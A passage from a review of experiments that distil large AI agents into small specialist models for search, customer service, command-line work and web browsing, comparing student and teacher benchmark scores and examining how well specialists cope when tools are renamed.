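The other technique, self-consistent action generation, is used while the student is doing a task. At each step, the student writes eight candidate actions, discards any that cause an error, and uses the one whose result comes up most often. This raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score by 2.2 points. Trying several actions is harmless when they are searches and calculations, but an agent that changes settings on a real computer can't try eight changes and keep one unless it can undo the rest. The technique also gives the student an advantage in the comparison with the teacher, which got only one candidate per step.

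Training used only two of the eight question sets. The 3-billion-parameter student reached 87% of the teacher's average score on those two and 76% on the other six. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the figures were 97% and 90%. The other six sets are only a mild test of generalisation, since they also contain factual and mathematical questions and require the same two tools.

### When a search goes wrong

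*Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a later experiment, used many more questions. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the runs of a teacher, Qwen3-32B, on 18,000 HotpotQA questions, keeping only runs with good answers. On new HotpotQA questions, the student still scored well below the teacher, at 47.9% compared with 60.3%.

The student made 1.89 searches per question, compared with the teacher's 3.02, even though a small model holds fewer facts and has more to look up. The teacher often answered partly from memory, and a student that imitates those runs can learn to do the same without having the teacher's knowledge. Highly knowledgeable teachers may therefore be poor examples for a small model unless developers make them look things up.

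*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model usually copes when the first search returns the answer, but falls short when it has to notice that the answer is missing, rewrite the query and search again. To teach it to do this, the researchers recorded two-search runs by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and kept only those for questions that model failed when limited to one search. They then focused the small model's extra training on cases where the second search mattered.

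Students can also continue from a mistake without detecting the error. In *BOUND* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student trained by imitation would make one bad step and then continue with steps that each looked sensible. In one case it introduced Jeff Bezos with no support from the evidence and built the rest of the search around him. Training that corrected the student at such points raised its score by 4.8 percentage points over imitation alone on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, and by 5.6 on an easier set. Both results fit the theory of compounding errors.

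In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep trying the same thing, the most visible form of this problem. Their teacher was GPT-4.1, and their eight students had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They collected 3,000 trajectories each on MATH and HotpotQA, kept the successful ones, and trained a separate add-on for each task, which made these models specialists in a fairly strict sense.

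Stalling was measured as each turn's highest overlap in wording with any earlier turn. For imitation-trained students, this overlap sometimes came close to 0.9 out of 1, so a turn could be almost a copy of an earlier one. Stalling was worse in smaller students and in longer runs, and it appeared even on the questions the students had trained on.

Their remedy, progress-aware distillation, lets the student attempt the training questions itself. Further training then makes the teacher's run more probable than the student's, by a margin that depends on how badly the student did:

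$$\text{margin} = c\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\max\{0,\; S_{\text{student}} - S_{\text{teacher}}\} + \tfrac{1}{2}W\right)$$

$S$ is the average repetition score of a run, $W$ is 1 if the student's answer was wrong and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a constant. A student that reached the right answer without repeating itself more than the teacher gets a margin of zero. The method also includes ordinary imitation, because some students became worse without it.

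Qwen3-4B was the best student. On new questions from the two training collections, its average score rose from 55.3% before training to 74.2% after imitation and 78.0% after the extra correction. The teacher scored 80.7%. On HotpotQA alone, the student scored 70.8% and the teacher 71.0%, a difference of one question in 500.

On three unfamiliar question sets, the same student rose from 41.9% to 58.4%, but the teacher scored 67.1%. The gap was 14 points on the hardest mathematics. So although the student nearly matched the teacher on HotpotQA, it did not do so more broadly. Larger students didn't always do better, either. An 8-billion-parameter student from the older Llama 3.1 family scored well below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

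Simpler ways to reduce repetition did little. Penalising repeated words during use left Qwen3-4B's HotpotQA score the same or worse, and giving it shortened teacher runs made little difference. Progress-aware training raised the score by about four points and, averaged over all eight students, cut the text consumed per run by a fifth. Training can therefore correct at least part of the tendency to get stuck. But these runs averaged about four turns, with a limit of ten, and models stall more as runs get longer.

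### Search specialists that beat a larger model

The quality of the trajectories can matter more than their number. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a student trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, matched or beat a rival 8-billion-parameter model trained on 13,000 runs. The teacher's failed runs were about three times as long as its successful ones. Most of these experiments keep only successful runs, so they also remove most of the long ones from the training data.

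*RE-TRAC* (2026) comes closest to showing that a small specialist can match a frontier model. Its 4-billion-parameter student, trained on 104,000 samples from a larger model, GLM-4.7, had roughly the mix of scores one would expect of a specialist. It answered 30.0% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 24.1%. On GAIA, a broader test of assistants with tools, the student scored 70.4% and Sonnet 71.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the student scored 22.2% and Sonnet 32%.

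The two models were tested under different conditions, though. The student worked in several rounds and carried a condensed record of each round into the next. This procedure also improved models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but Claude's score came from earlier studies that didn't use it. The procedure may therefore account for some of the student's lead.

### Legal documents and hidden tool results

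The usual practice of excluding tool results from the training loss had been supported more by argument than by measurement. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested it as part of AgentTune, a software library for training agents. The teacher was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that had learned through reinforcement learning to search contracts. A 0.5-billion-parameter student learned to answer questions about commercial contracts, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student worked on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Scores are the percentage of first answers that were correct.

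| Training | Contracts, 0.5 billion | Court cases, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| Answers only | 28.5 | 33.1 |
| Answers with written reasoning | 36.5 | 44.2 |
| Trajectories, tool results included in the loss | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| Trajectories, tool results excluded | 45.8 | 55.4 |

Training students on full trajectories helped more than training them on answers or reasoning, and not training them to predict the tool results added another five or six points. On contracts, excluding the retrieved text from what the student learned to predict raised precision (the share of returned answers that were right) from 39.4% to 48.5%, but the student found somewhat less of the correct material.

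These students are hard to compare with their teacher because its published score on contracts, 69.0%, is for exact matches on questions that require several facts, and the students were scored on a different measure. The teacher is also small enough to fit on a common gaming graphics card, so the experiment is good evidence about how to train a very small agent but little evidence about whether one could catch up with a frontier agent.

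### Customer service at a hundredth of the cost

Companies often give a frontier model a written procedure to follow in every conversation. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead trained such a procedure into a small model. They drew it as a flowchart, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write sample conversations along different paths through it, and fine-tuned the small model on those. In use, the small model received only a short instruction such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant".

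The tests covered three procedures, with 200 simulated customers for each, and compared the student models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 working from the complete flowchart. Task success is scored from 1 to 5.

| Procedure | Student | Training conversations | Student's task success | Claude's task success | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps | 3 billion | 1,912 | 4.11 | 4.53 | 128 times |
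| Zoom support, 14 steps | 8 billion | 6,264 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 296 times |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | 8 billion | 2,700 | 4.47 | 4.78 | 462 times |

The 8-billion-parameter students reached 87 to 98% of Claude's scores on five measures of quality. These percentages are slightly inflated because the lowest possible score is 1 out of 5. Subtracting 1 from both the student's and Claude's scores reduces the lowest percentage from 87% to 83%. This was for the accuracy of information about Zoom, which suggests that the student learned the procedure better than the facts.

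Travel booking shows most clearly how much of this came from the training. The same 3-billion-parameter model, untrained but with a program giving it instructions at each step, scored 3.93 for task success. Training raised that to 4.11, a real but small gain.

The grading is a weaker point, because Claude graded the results after also writing the training conversations and playing the customers. When Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade everything, the students still reached 83 to 99% of Claude's scores, but some rankings changed. On insurance claims, the student had narrowly beaten a version of Claude that an external program guided step by step, by 4.47 to 4.42. Under GPT-4.1's grading, it lost by 4.16 to 4.64.

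A more basic problem is that the agents in the published transcripts only talk. The insurance agent confirms a customer's cover and authorises a rental car, but it isn't connected to a policy database or rental system. The travel agent gets full marks for task success after recommending a visit to Japan in late May or early June for the Gion Festival, which Kyoto holds in July. An agent can therefore score as well by confidently making something up as by taking a correct action.

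Customer service with working tools is harder. In *XYEval* (2026), five frontier models from 2026 completed 81–90% of simulated retail tasks. Adding misleading suggestions lowered the scores to 54–79%. A small model that had learned only to hold plausible conversations could do much worse.

The cost claim also assumes that the small model handles many requests at once. Dennis and colleagues compare Claude's list price with the cost of renting a data-centre graphics card for $2.50 an hour and keeping it busy with 64 requests at a time. If the card handled one Zoom conversation at a time, at the reported 29.5 seconds each, renting it would cost about 2 cents per conversation. Claude costs about 10 cents, so the saving would be fivefold instead of nearly three-hundredfold. Someone running a single agent therefore couldn't get close to the published figure, though a company with heavy traffic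 could.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline, but still a useful one. A model with 3 to 8 billion parameters can learn from a few thousand examples to follow a branching procedure of up to 55 steps, without being shown the procedure at inference time.

### Reusing a teacher's experience without training

In *AgentDistill*, Qiu, Juan and colleagues (2025) had a teacher agent, which combined Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, solve problems and save the programs it wrote. A language model then generalised these programs and merged similar ones into a toolbox for the students. The researchers used 100 examples for each of three tests, which produced between one and 13 tools per test.

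In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. The toolbox for it held one tool, a program from the teacher, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 21.7% to 64.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 72.7% to 79.7%. The teacher scored 99%. Both students used the tool on every puzzle, but Llama still failed more than a third of them. Besides having the right tool, a student had to call it correctly and use the result.

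The gains were smaller on two sets of questions about medical images. Llama improved from 49.3% to 59.3% on one, where the teacher scored 66%. On the other, Qwen3-8B scored 53.0% before it received any tools, which was already above the teacher's 52%, so matching the teacher on that test means little.

In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) fed successful and failed runs from GPT-5.6-sol, a recent frontier model, through a small model and recorded the small model's activations. They averaged the differences between the activations for successes and failures to get a direction. Before each response, they shifted the small model's activations in that direction, without changing its parameters.

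The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Qwen3.6-27B completed 33.7% unmodified, 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on 124 of the frontier model's trajectories, and 39.3% with the nudge. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 54.5%. In one task, the unmodified model noted that separators between text fields might affect a count but submitted its first total anyway. The nudged model compared the alternatives and corrected its answer, as the frontier model had done.

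These percentages correspond to 30, 32 and 35 tasks, and differences that small could be due to chance. The nudge helped all three models that Du and colleagues tried, on both Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A more serious objection is that the trajectories came from the same collection of tasks as the test. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on new tasks, so the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with these tasks.

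### The remaining gaps

The table collects the main comparisons. Scores are percentages unless it states otherwise, and a dash means there is no directly comparable figure.

| Experiment | Student | Teacher | Test | Before | After | Teacher's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | Eight question sets | 36.5 | 42.6 | 46.0 | 3.4 |
| Kang and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | Eight question sets | 1.8 | 21.9 | 46.0 | 24.1 |
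| *Search, Do not Guess* | 1.7 billion | Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA | – | 47.9 | 60.3 | 12.4 |
| Cao and colleagues | 4 billion | GPT-4.1 | Familiar question sets | 55.3 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 2.7 |
| Cao and colleagues | 4 billion | GPT-4.1 | Unfamiliar question sets | 41.9 | 58.4 | 67.1 | 8.7 |
| Lyngkhoi and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Qwen3.5-9B | Contracts | 29.4 | 45.8 | – | – |
| Dennis and colleagues | 8 billion | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Insurance claims, out of 5 | – | 4.47 | 4.78 | 0.31 |
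| Qiu and colleagues | 8 billion (Llama) | Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o | Game of 24 | 21.7 | 64.0 | 99 | 35.0 |
| Du and colleagues | 27 billion | GPT-5.6-sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 33.7 | 39.3 | 54.5 | 15.2 |

In most cases where the gap is small, the teacher was old or modest. GPT-4.1 was about a year and a half old when Cao and colleagues published their results, and the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen teachers were never frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had stronger successors when Dennis and colleagues used it as their standard and when *RE-TRAC* used it. Claude Sonnet 4 was new when Qiu and colleagues tested it in mid-2025, but newer models have long since overtaken it.

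Only one teacher in the table, GPT-5.6-sol, was a 2026 frontier model, and it kept a 15-point lead over a 27-billion-parameter student. The other students might be at least as far behind today's models. But one can't calculate how far by adding the difference between an old teacher and a new one to the student's gap with the old teacher, because a better teacher would also have supplied better trajectories.

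## Experiments on command-line work, software set-up and computer operation

Command-line work takes many more turns than most of the search and calculation tasks above, which end within a handful. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash on samples from six collections of terminal and software tasks, and its runs averaged 15 to 44 turns, depending on the collection.

The errors are also more varied. *PIPer* lists 11 kinds of mistake in the set-up scripts that GPT-4o wrote for 40 software projects, plus three kinds of obstacle in the projects themselves. For a quarter of the projects, the script left out a package that the code needed but the configuration files didn't list. A model can sometimes answer a trivia question from memory, but to find out what is missing from a computer it has never seen, it has to run a command, read the result and change its plan.

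Command-line work, software set-up and computer operation are the harmless tasks most similar to running software on an unfamiliar machine, except for tests in which an agent sets up an AI model on new hardware.

### Setting up software with a single script

*EnvBench* (2025) tests software set-up on 329 Python projects and 665 projects in Java and related languages. For each Python project, the model must write a script that installs everything the code depends on. The script passes if it finishes without an error and a checking program then finds that every package the code refers to is installed. The best method in the original study set up 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the others.

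JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained Qwen3-8B on the Python part to produce PIPer. PIPer receives a description of the project and the machine, then writes one script without seeing what happens when the script runs, so it is not strictly an agent.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 2,500 scripts written by Qwen3-32B. All had run to the end without an error, but some had not set up the project correctly. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Running every practice script in its own container would have been expensive, so GPT-4.1 read each script and predicted the outcome. A reply with no script earned −1, and a script that GPT-4.1 expected to crash earned 0. Any other script started at 1 and lost 0.01 for each package reference GPT-4.1 expected it to leave unresolved, with a minimum of 0.

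The table shows the number of tasks each model solved. Repo2Run is a second set-up test, with 420 projects that aren't in EnvBench. The Terminal-Bench column is for an early version with 80 tasks, which the model works on over many turns.

| Model | EnvBench, average run | EnvBench, best of 5 | Repo2Run, best of 5 | Terminal-Bench, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 2.6 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
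| Fine-tuning only | 13.0 | 25 | 98 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 11.8 | 19 | 77 | 9 |
| PIPer (both) | 19 | 27 | 103 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher | 16.2 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 29 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 43 | 106 | 45 |

A model needed to solve 19 of EnvBench's 329 projects (less than 6%) to match GPT-4o, and GPT-5 solved less than 8%. It is easier for a small model to match a larger one on a test that every model mostly fails.

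Repeated attempts also helped GPT-5 more than PIPer. GPT-5 solved 25 projects in one run and 43 over five, while PIPer went from 19 to 27, so PIPer was failing on many of the same projects each time. Five PIPer runs still solved slightly more projects than one GPT-5 run, at less than a fourteenth of the cost.

Reinforcement learning used 228 of the 329 test projects, which could have inflated PIPer's score, although the model never saw correct answers for them. The researchers found no strong sign of memorisation on the projects they had held back. PIPer's result on Repo2Run, the cleaner test, is more impressive. It solved 103 projects, while GPT-5, then a frontier model, solved 106.

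In the last column, the finished model solved four Terminal-Bench tasks, down from the original model's eight, although *PIPer* concludes that its trained models "maintain reasonable performance" on the benchmark. Fine-tuning caused the drop, since the version trained only with reinforcement learning solved nine. Learning to write one good script apparently made the model worse at working through a problem step by step, even though both involve the same commands.

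### Half a million terminal trajectories

Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version most researchers used in 2026, has 89 tasks, such as compiling code, configuring a system or training a model. Each comes with a written instruction, a container to work in, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution that the agent doesn't see. The standard harness, Terminus 2, provides a single terminal window and sends the agent's keystrokes to it.

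Nemotron-Terminal is NVIDIA's family of specialist models for command-line work. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on about 490,000 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, without reinforcement learning. Somewhat less than half of the trajectories came from existing problems in mathematics, coding and software repair, which they adapted for the terminal, and the rest came from new terminal tasks.

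| Model | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 8 billion | 2.5% | 13.0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-14B | 14 billion | 4.0% | 20.2% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 32 billion | 3.4% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher | 685 billion | – | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, best model listed | not published | – | 57.8% |

The largest student closed about 70% of the gap to its teacher, and the smallest closed about 30%. Even the largest scored 30 points below the February 2026 frontier.

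Some of the improvement probably came from learning to use the harness. Terminus 2 expects replies in a strict format, and Ivison and colleagues find it brittle with small models. Untrained Qwen3-32B scores 3.4% in the table but 7.5% in another study that used whichever harness suited each model better.

The gains were also uneven across types of work. The 32-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 31.1% on the nine system-administration tasks and from 5.0% to 31.7% on the 24 software-engineering tasks. It still solved none of the mathematics or scientific-computing tasks. Most categories contain so few tasks that only the larger differences are informative.

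Pi and colleagues found, surprisingly, that an 8-billion-parameter student scored 12.4% when trained on every trajectory from the invented tasks, but 5.1% when trained only on the successful ones. They suggest that failed runs are useful because they contain realistic errors and attempts at recovery. That may be right, but the filter also removed more than two thirds of the data, and the smaller training set could also explain the lower score.

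### Why the strongest teacher did worst

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 comparisons to find out what makes good training data for agents. Their final set has 100,000 trajectories recorded from the open-weight model GLM-4.7. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on it raised the average score over seven kinds of agent test from 22.8% to 44.8%, and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score from 7.5% to 26.2%. In their own test, Nemotron-Terminal-32B scored 25.1%, so the two models are about level on terminal work.

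They recorded five teachers on the same mix of tasks and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on each set of trajectories. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the tests but produced the worst student, which is a problem for anyone hoping to copy a frontier agent directly. Its student scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench and 21.7% on software repair, while GLM-4.7's student scored 8.6% and 28.0%.

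This looks like the learnability gap found in reasoning problems, though the cause may be more mundane, since closed models often hide most of their reasoning. Either way, it seems a frontier agent's raw trajectories can be poor training data, and a weaker open model can be a better teacher.

Models learned more from longer trajectories than from short ones. Of the filters tested, discarding trajectories with fewer than five turns gave the best results, even with the total amount of text held constant. This fits Pi and colleagues' guess about the value of recoveries, since a longer trajectory has more room for them.

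### Newer students and the distance to the frontier

Both projects used Qwen3 models from 2025. By the summer of 2026, other researchers had moved on to Qwen3.5, which is much stronger before fine-tuning. *FACET* (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on only 1,200 successful trajectories and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 17.6% to 24.7%, the 9-billion from 27.3% to 35.6%, and the 27-billion from 40.8% to 47.6%. The largest scored slightly below a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, which reached 49.1%.

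*Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained the same 27-billion-parameter model on 32,000 records and got better results. The model scored 52.8% on version 2.0 and 58.1% on version 2.1, gains of 11 to 12 points.

In about seven months, the best small specialists went from 27% to 53% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to Claude Opus 4.5's score at the start of that period. It's harder to tell how much frontier models improved over the same period. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports 58.3% for GPT-5.5 with the standard harness, but on a sample of only 36 tasks, so each task is worth almost three points. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.5. The standard harness may also lower frontier models' scores, since many leading terminal agents depend on elaborate harnesses of their own, as Pi and colleagues note.

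Before-and-after comparisons within a study are much more reliable than small differences between studies, because the same model can score quite differently from one study to another. Ivison and colleagues measured Qwen3.6-27B at 43.6% on version 2.1, whereas Du and colleagues measured it at 33.7% in the experiment with nudged activations. Qwen3.5-9B scored 20.5% in one study and 27.3% in another. These discrepancies are about as large as the effects of training. A small student's score of 58.1% therefore doesn't show that it outperforms GPT-5.6-sol, which averaged 54.5% in Du and colleagues' set-up.

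According to *TerminalWorld* (2026), benchmark tasks often differ from developers' real work, so high scores may not reflect competence at routine jobs.

### Operating a web browser

A web agent has to read pages designed for people, and websites change from day to day. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained to work from screenshots alone. For each screenshot, the model writes a short thought and then an action, such as a click at a particular point.

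To make the training data, a planning agent and a browsing agent, both running on larger models, attempted invented tasks on real websites. Three language-model checkers then decided which attempts had succeeded. This produced 145,603 trajectories at about $1 each.

Long tasks were difficult to record. On tasks found by exploring a broad collection of websites, 43% of attempts passed the checks, and the successful ones averaged five actions. On shopping lists of three to seven items, 21% passed, and those averaged 51 actions. The researchers also removed completed runs with persistent loops in the planning agent's log, which were up to a quarter of shopping-list runs and 7.5% of single-item runs. This left about 100,000 trajectories from exploration and 1,700 from shopping lists, so little of the student's training data covered long tasks.

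Fara-7B scored 17 to 24 points below an agent running GPT-5 on all four web tests. On WebVoyager, the easiest of them, it scored 73.5% with the benchmark's automatic judge but 62% with human graders. Other models also scored lower with human graders, so the automatic scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often they succeed.

Task length explains some, but not all, of Fara-7B's gap to GPT-5. Fara-7B trailed by 10 points at buying a single item (52.4% to 62.5%) and by 35 points at comparing prices across shops. But it also trailed by 34 points at finding leisure activities, which usually involves one website.

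Its successor, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), provides a better comparison of student and teacher. The team used GPT-5.4 as the teacher and fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on the same data. Their own test, WebTailBench, separately scores whether an agent took the right steps and whether it ended with the right result. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Fara-7B | Fara1.5, 4 billion | Fara1.5, 9 billion | Fara1.5, 27 billion | GPT-5.4 teacher |
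|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 73.5 | 80.8 | 86.6 | 89.3 | 93.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 34.1 | 57.3 | 63.4 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
| WebTailBench, steps | 48.8 | 60.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 79.6 |
| WebTailBench, result | 24.1 | 27.4 | 32.3 | 40.2 | 57.4 |

The 9-billion-parameter model scored 29 points higher than Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the better teacher, because the starting model and the training tasks also changed.

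Awadallah and colleagues made one change to address the problem of teachers that are too strong for a student to imitate. They prohibited GPT-5.4, the teacher, from using complicated web addresses to skip a site's menus and forms. A small model would have trouble composing such addresses, and copying them would have taught it nothing about using the site.

On WebTailBench, the largest student scored 7 points below its teacher for taking the right steps and 17 points below for reaching the right result. It often did most of a task correctly but got the outcome wrong, as one would expect when small errors add up.

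These web tests give agents few chances to make mistakes with lasting consequences. On WebTailBench, an agent gets credit for stopping before a purchase that it lacks the permission or information to complete. Microsoft trained the newer models to finish such actions once a user approves, partly on six imitation websites that it could reset after each run, but the public benchmarks rarely test this.

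### How close the specialists came to their teachers

The table lists the cases where student and teacher took the same test. The last column is the student's failure rate divided by the teacher's, so 2 means the student failed twice as often.

| Student | Teacher | Test | Student's score (%) | Teacher's score (%) | Gap in points | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPer, 8 billion | Qwen3-32B | EnvBench | 5.8 | 4.9 | student ahead by 0.9 | 0.99 |
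| PIPer, 8 billion | Qwen3-32B | Repo2Run, best of 5 | 24.5 | 16.9 | student ahead by 7.6 | 0.91 |
| Nemotron-Terminal, 8 billion | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.0 | 38.2 | 25.2 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron-Terminal, 32 billion | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 27.4 | 38.2 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Fara1.5, 9 billion | GPT-5.4 | WebVoyager | 86.6 | 93.4 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Fara1.5, 9 billion | GPT-5.4 | Online-Mind2Web | 63.4 | 83.4 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
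| Fara1.5, 27 billion | GPT-5.4 | WebVoyager | 89.3 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Fara1.5, 27 billion | GPT-5.4 | WebTailBench, result | 40.2 | 57.4 | 17.2 | 1.4 |

Specialists may come closest to their teachers on tasks that are short and have results a program can check. The evidence for short tasks is fairly good. PIPer, the only student that outperformed its teacher, had to write just one script, and it did worse when the work took many turns. But its teacher was also a modest model that failed about 95% of the EnvBench projects, so PIPer had less to catch up on than the other students.

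Whether a task is checked automatically doesn't predict the size of the performance gaps as well. They are large on Terminal-Bench, which has strict automatic tests, and small on WebVoyager, where a language model judges the results. PIPer's training also used a language model, GPT-4.1, to predict the result of a check instead of running it.

The tests that check solutions can also be poor. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the tests for 14,601 terminal practice tasks written by another model. It judged the tests too weak to enforce a correct solution in 76% of the tasks, and found the answer already in the container in another 11%. Repairing or dropping the faulty tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter student's score from 59.8% to 65.6% on an easier version of Terminal-Bench. The gain on the full version was two points, which could be due to chance.

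The score gap between the 27-billion-parameter web agent and GPT-5.4 is smallest on WebVoyager. But the agent fails 1.6 times as often as GPT-5.4 on that test, compared with 1.4 times as often on the much harder WebTailBench. Score gaps look small on easy tests partly because high scores leave little room for a difference. The failure ratio is more informative for someone who needs a long series of tasks to succeed.

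### What data, size and reinforcement learning each added

More trajectories helped when they came from altered tasks, but not clearly when they came from repeating the same ones. Raoof and colleagues increased a training set from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories by recording the same tasks again and saw no clear improvement. When they used reworded and modified versions of some tasks instead, their 32-billion-parameter student gained five points on Terminal-Bench. Across projects, too, a larger training set did not always produce a higher score. According to figures collected in *Terminal-Universe*, CLI-Universe-32B scored 33.4% after training on 6,000 trajectories, while Nemotron-Terminal-32B scored 27.4% after training on 490,000. Both specialists started from Qwen3-32B.

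Larger students consistently scored higher after training. The three Qwen3 models that NVIDIA used all scored between 2.5% and 4.0% on terminal tasks before training. After training on the same data, they scored 13%, 20% and 27%, in order of size. Among the Fara1.5 models, going from 4 to 27 billion parameters added 15 points on Online-Mind2Web and 13 on WebTailBench.

Reinforcement learning can improve results about as much as using a larger student, though its effect varies far more. It raised PIPer's fine-tuned model from 13 to 19 projects per run. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 trajectories, and it scored 6.7% on Terminal-Bench. Reinforcement learning then doubled the score to 13.5%. This beat the 10.9% from fine-tuning on 100,000 trajectories, although the larger training set was better for software repair.

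That doubling depended on the choice of practice tasks. Raoof and colleagues tried eight collections, and with the other seven the student scored between 6.4% and 8.6%, hardly better than before. The successful collection consisted of short programming puzzles with solutions of about 20 lines. Practising on them replaced the student's repeated thinking and searching with a short routine of exploring, making the change and submitting.

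Without fine-tuning first, the same reinforcement learning raised the original Qwen3-8B only from 1.5% to 1.9%, as the theory predicts for a model that almost never succeeds. Qwen3.5-9B didn't need fine-tuning first. Ivison and colleagues raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6% by reinforcement learning alone, and to 27.3% when it invented and repaired its own practice tasks with no stronger model involved. Their method barely improved Qwen3.6-27B, which went from 43.6% to 43.9%. That model was already good at the tasks, so it may have needed harder ones.

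The choice of starting model mattered more than any of these. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 1.1% without extra training, while Qwen3.5-9B, which is nearly the same size and roughly a year newer, scored 20.5%. In the same tests, training on existing collections of trajectories improved the older model by as much as 9 points but made the newer one worse by as much as 10. *FACET* and *Terminal-Universe* show that trajectories can still improve Qwen3.5, but they had to be better than those that improved Qwen3.

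## How specialists perform when tools or tasks change

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that a better starting model helps more than extra imitation data. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a broad mix of requests. Paid raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests of facts, coding and problem-solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. Using larger starting models steadily improved performance.

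The students mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, whether or not the answers were right.

Imitation worked much better when the training focused on one narrow kind of question. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after training on the broad mix. After training on about 6,000 similar questions and answers written by ChatGPT, it scored 27, close to ChatGPT's 31.

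Later experiments support the findings that narrow imitation works and that a good starting model helps. They don't support the stronger claim that fine-tuning adds almost no ability, since Nemotron-Terminal and other terminal specialists made large gains on tests that a model can't pass by sounding confident. But agents can still imitate superficially, by learning which commands worked in their training environment without learning what those commands do. A test in the same environment can't detect this, so researchers change the environment and test again.

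### Renamed tools

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li et al., 2026) renamed the actions in 16 simulated environments from two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentGym, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in the other. The tasks stayed the same, and each action still had an accurate description. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He et al., 2025) made five similar changes to ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, by rewording or reordering its actions. The table shows each study's scores averaged over its changes.

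| Environment | Specialist | Before | After | General model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop (AgentBench) | AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.8 | GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 53.5 |
| Online shop (AgentGym) | Qwen3-8B, trained | 86.4 | 82.6 | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| Science laboratory (AgentGym) | Qwen3-8B, trained | 86.2 | 63.3 | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.1 | 53.0 |
| Household chores (AgentGym) | Qwen3-8B, trained | 51.0 | 37.0 | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 46.0 | 49.5 |
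| Household chores (Fu and colleagues) | Agent-FLAN, 8 billion | 67.2 | 30.9 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.4 | 21.2 |

The first row is the most dramatic result. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) found much the same in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. After they renamed "search" and "click" to "find" and "press", AgentLM-7B's score in the shop fell from 78.9 to 5.5. Error messages didn't always help. In one run that Gu and colleagues examined, a trained agent kept trying to "click" even though the shop's replies listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions.

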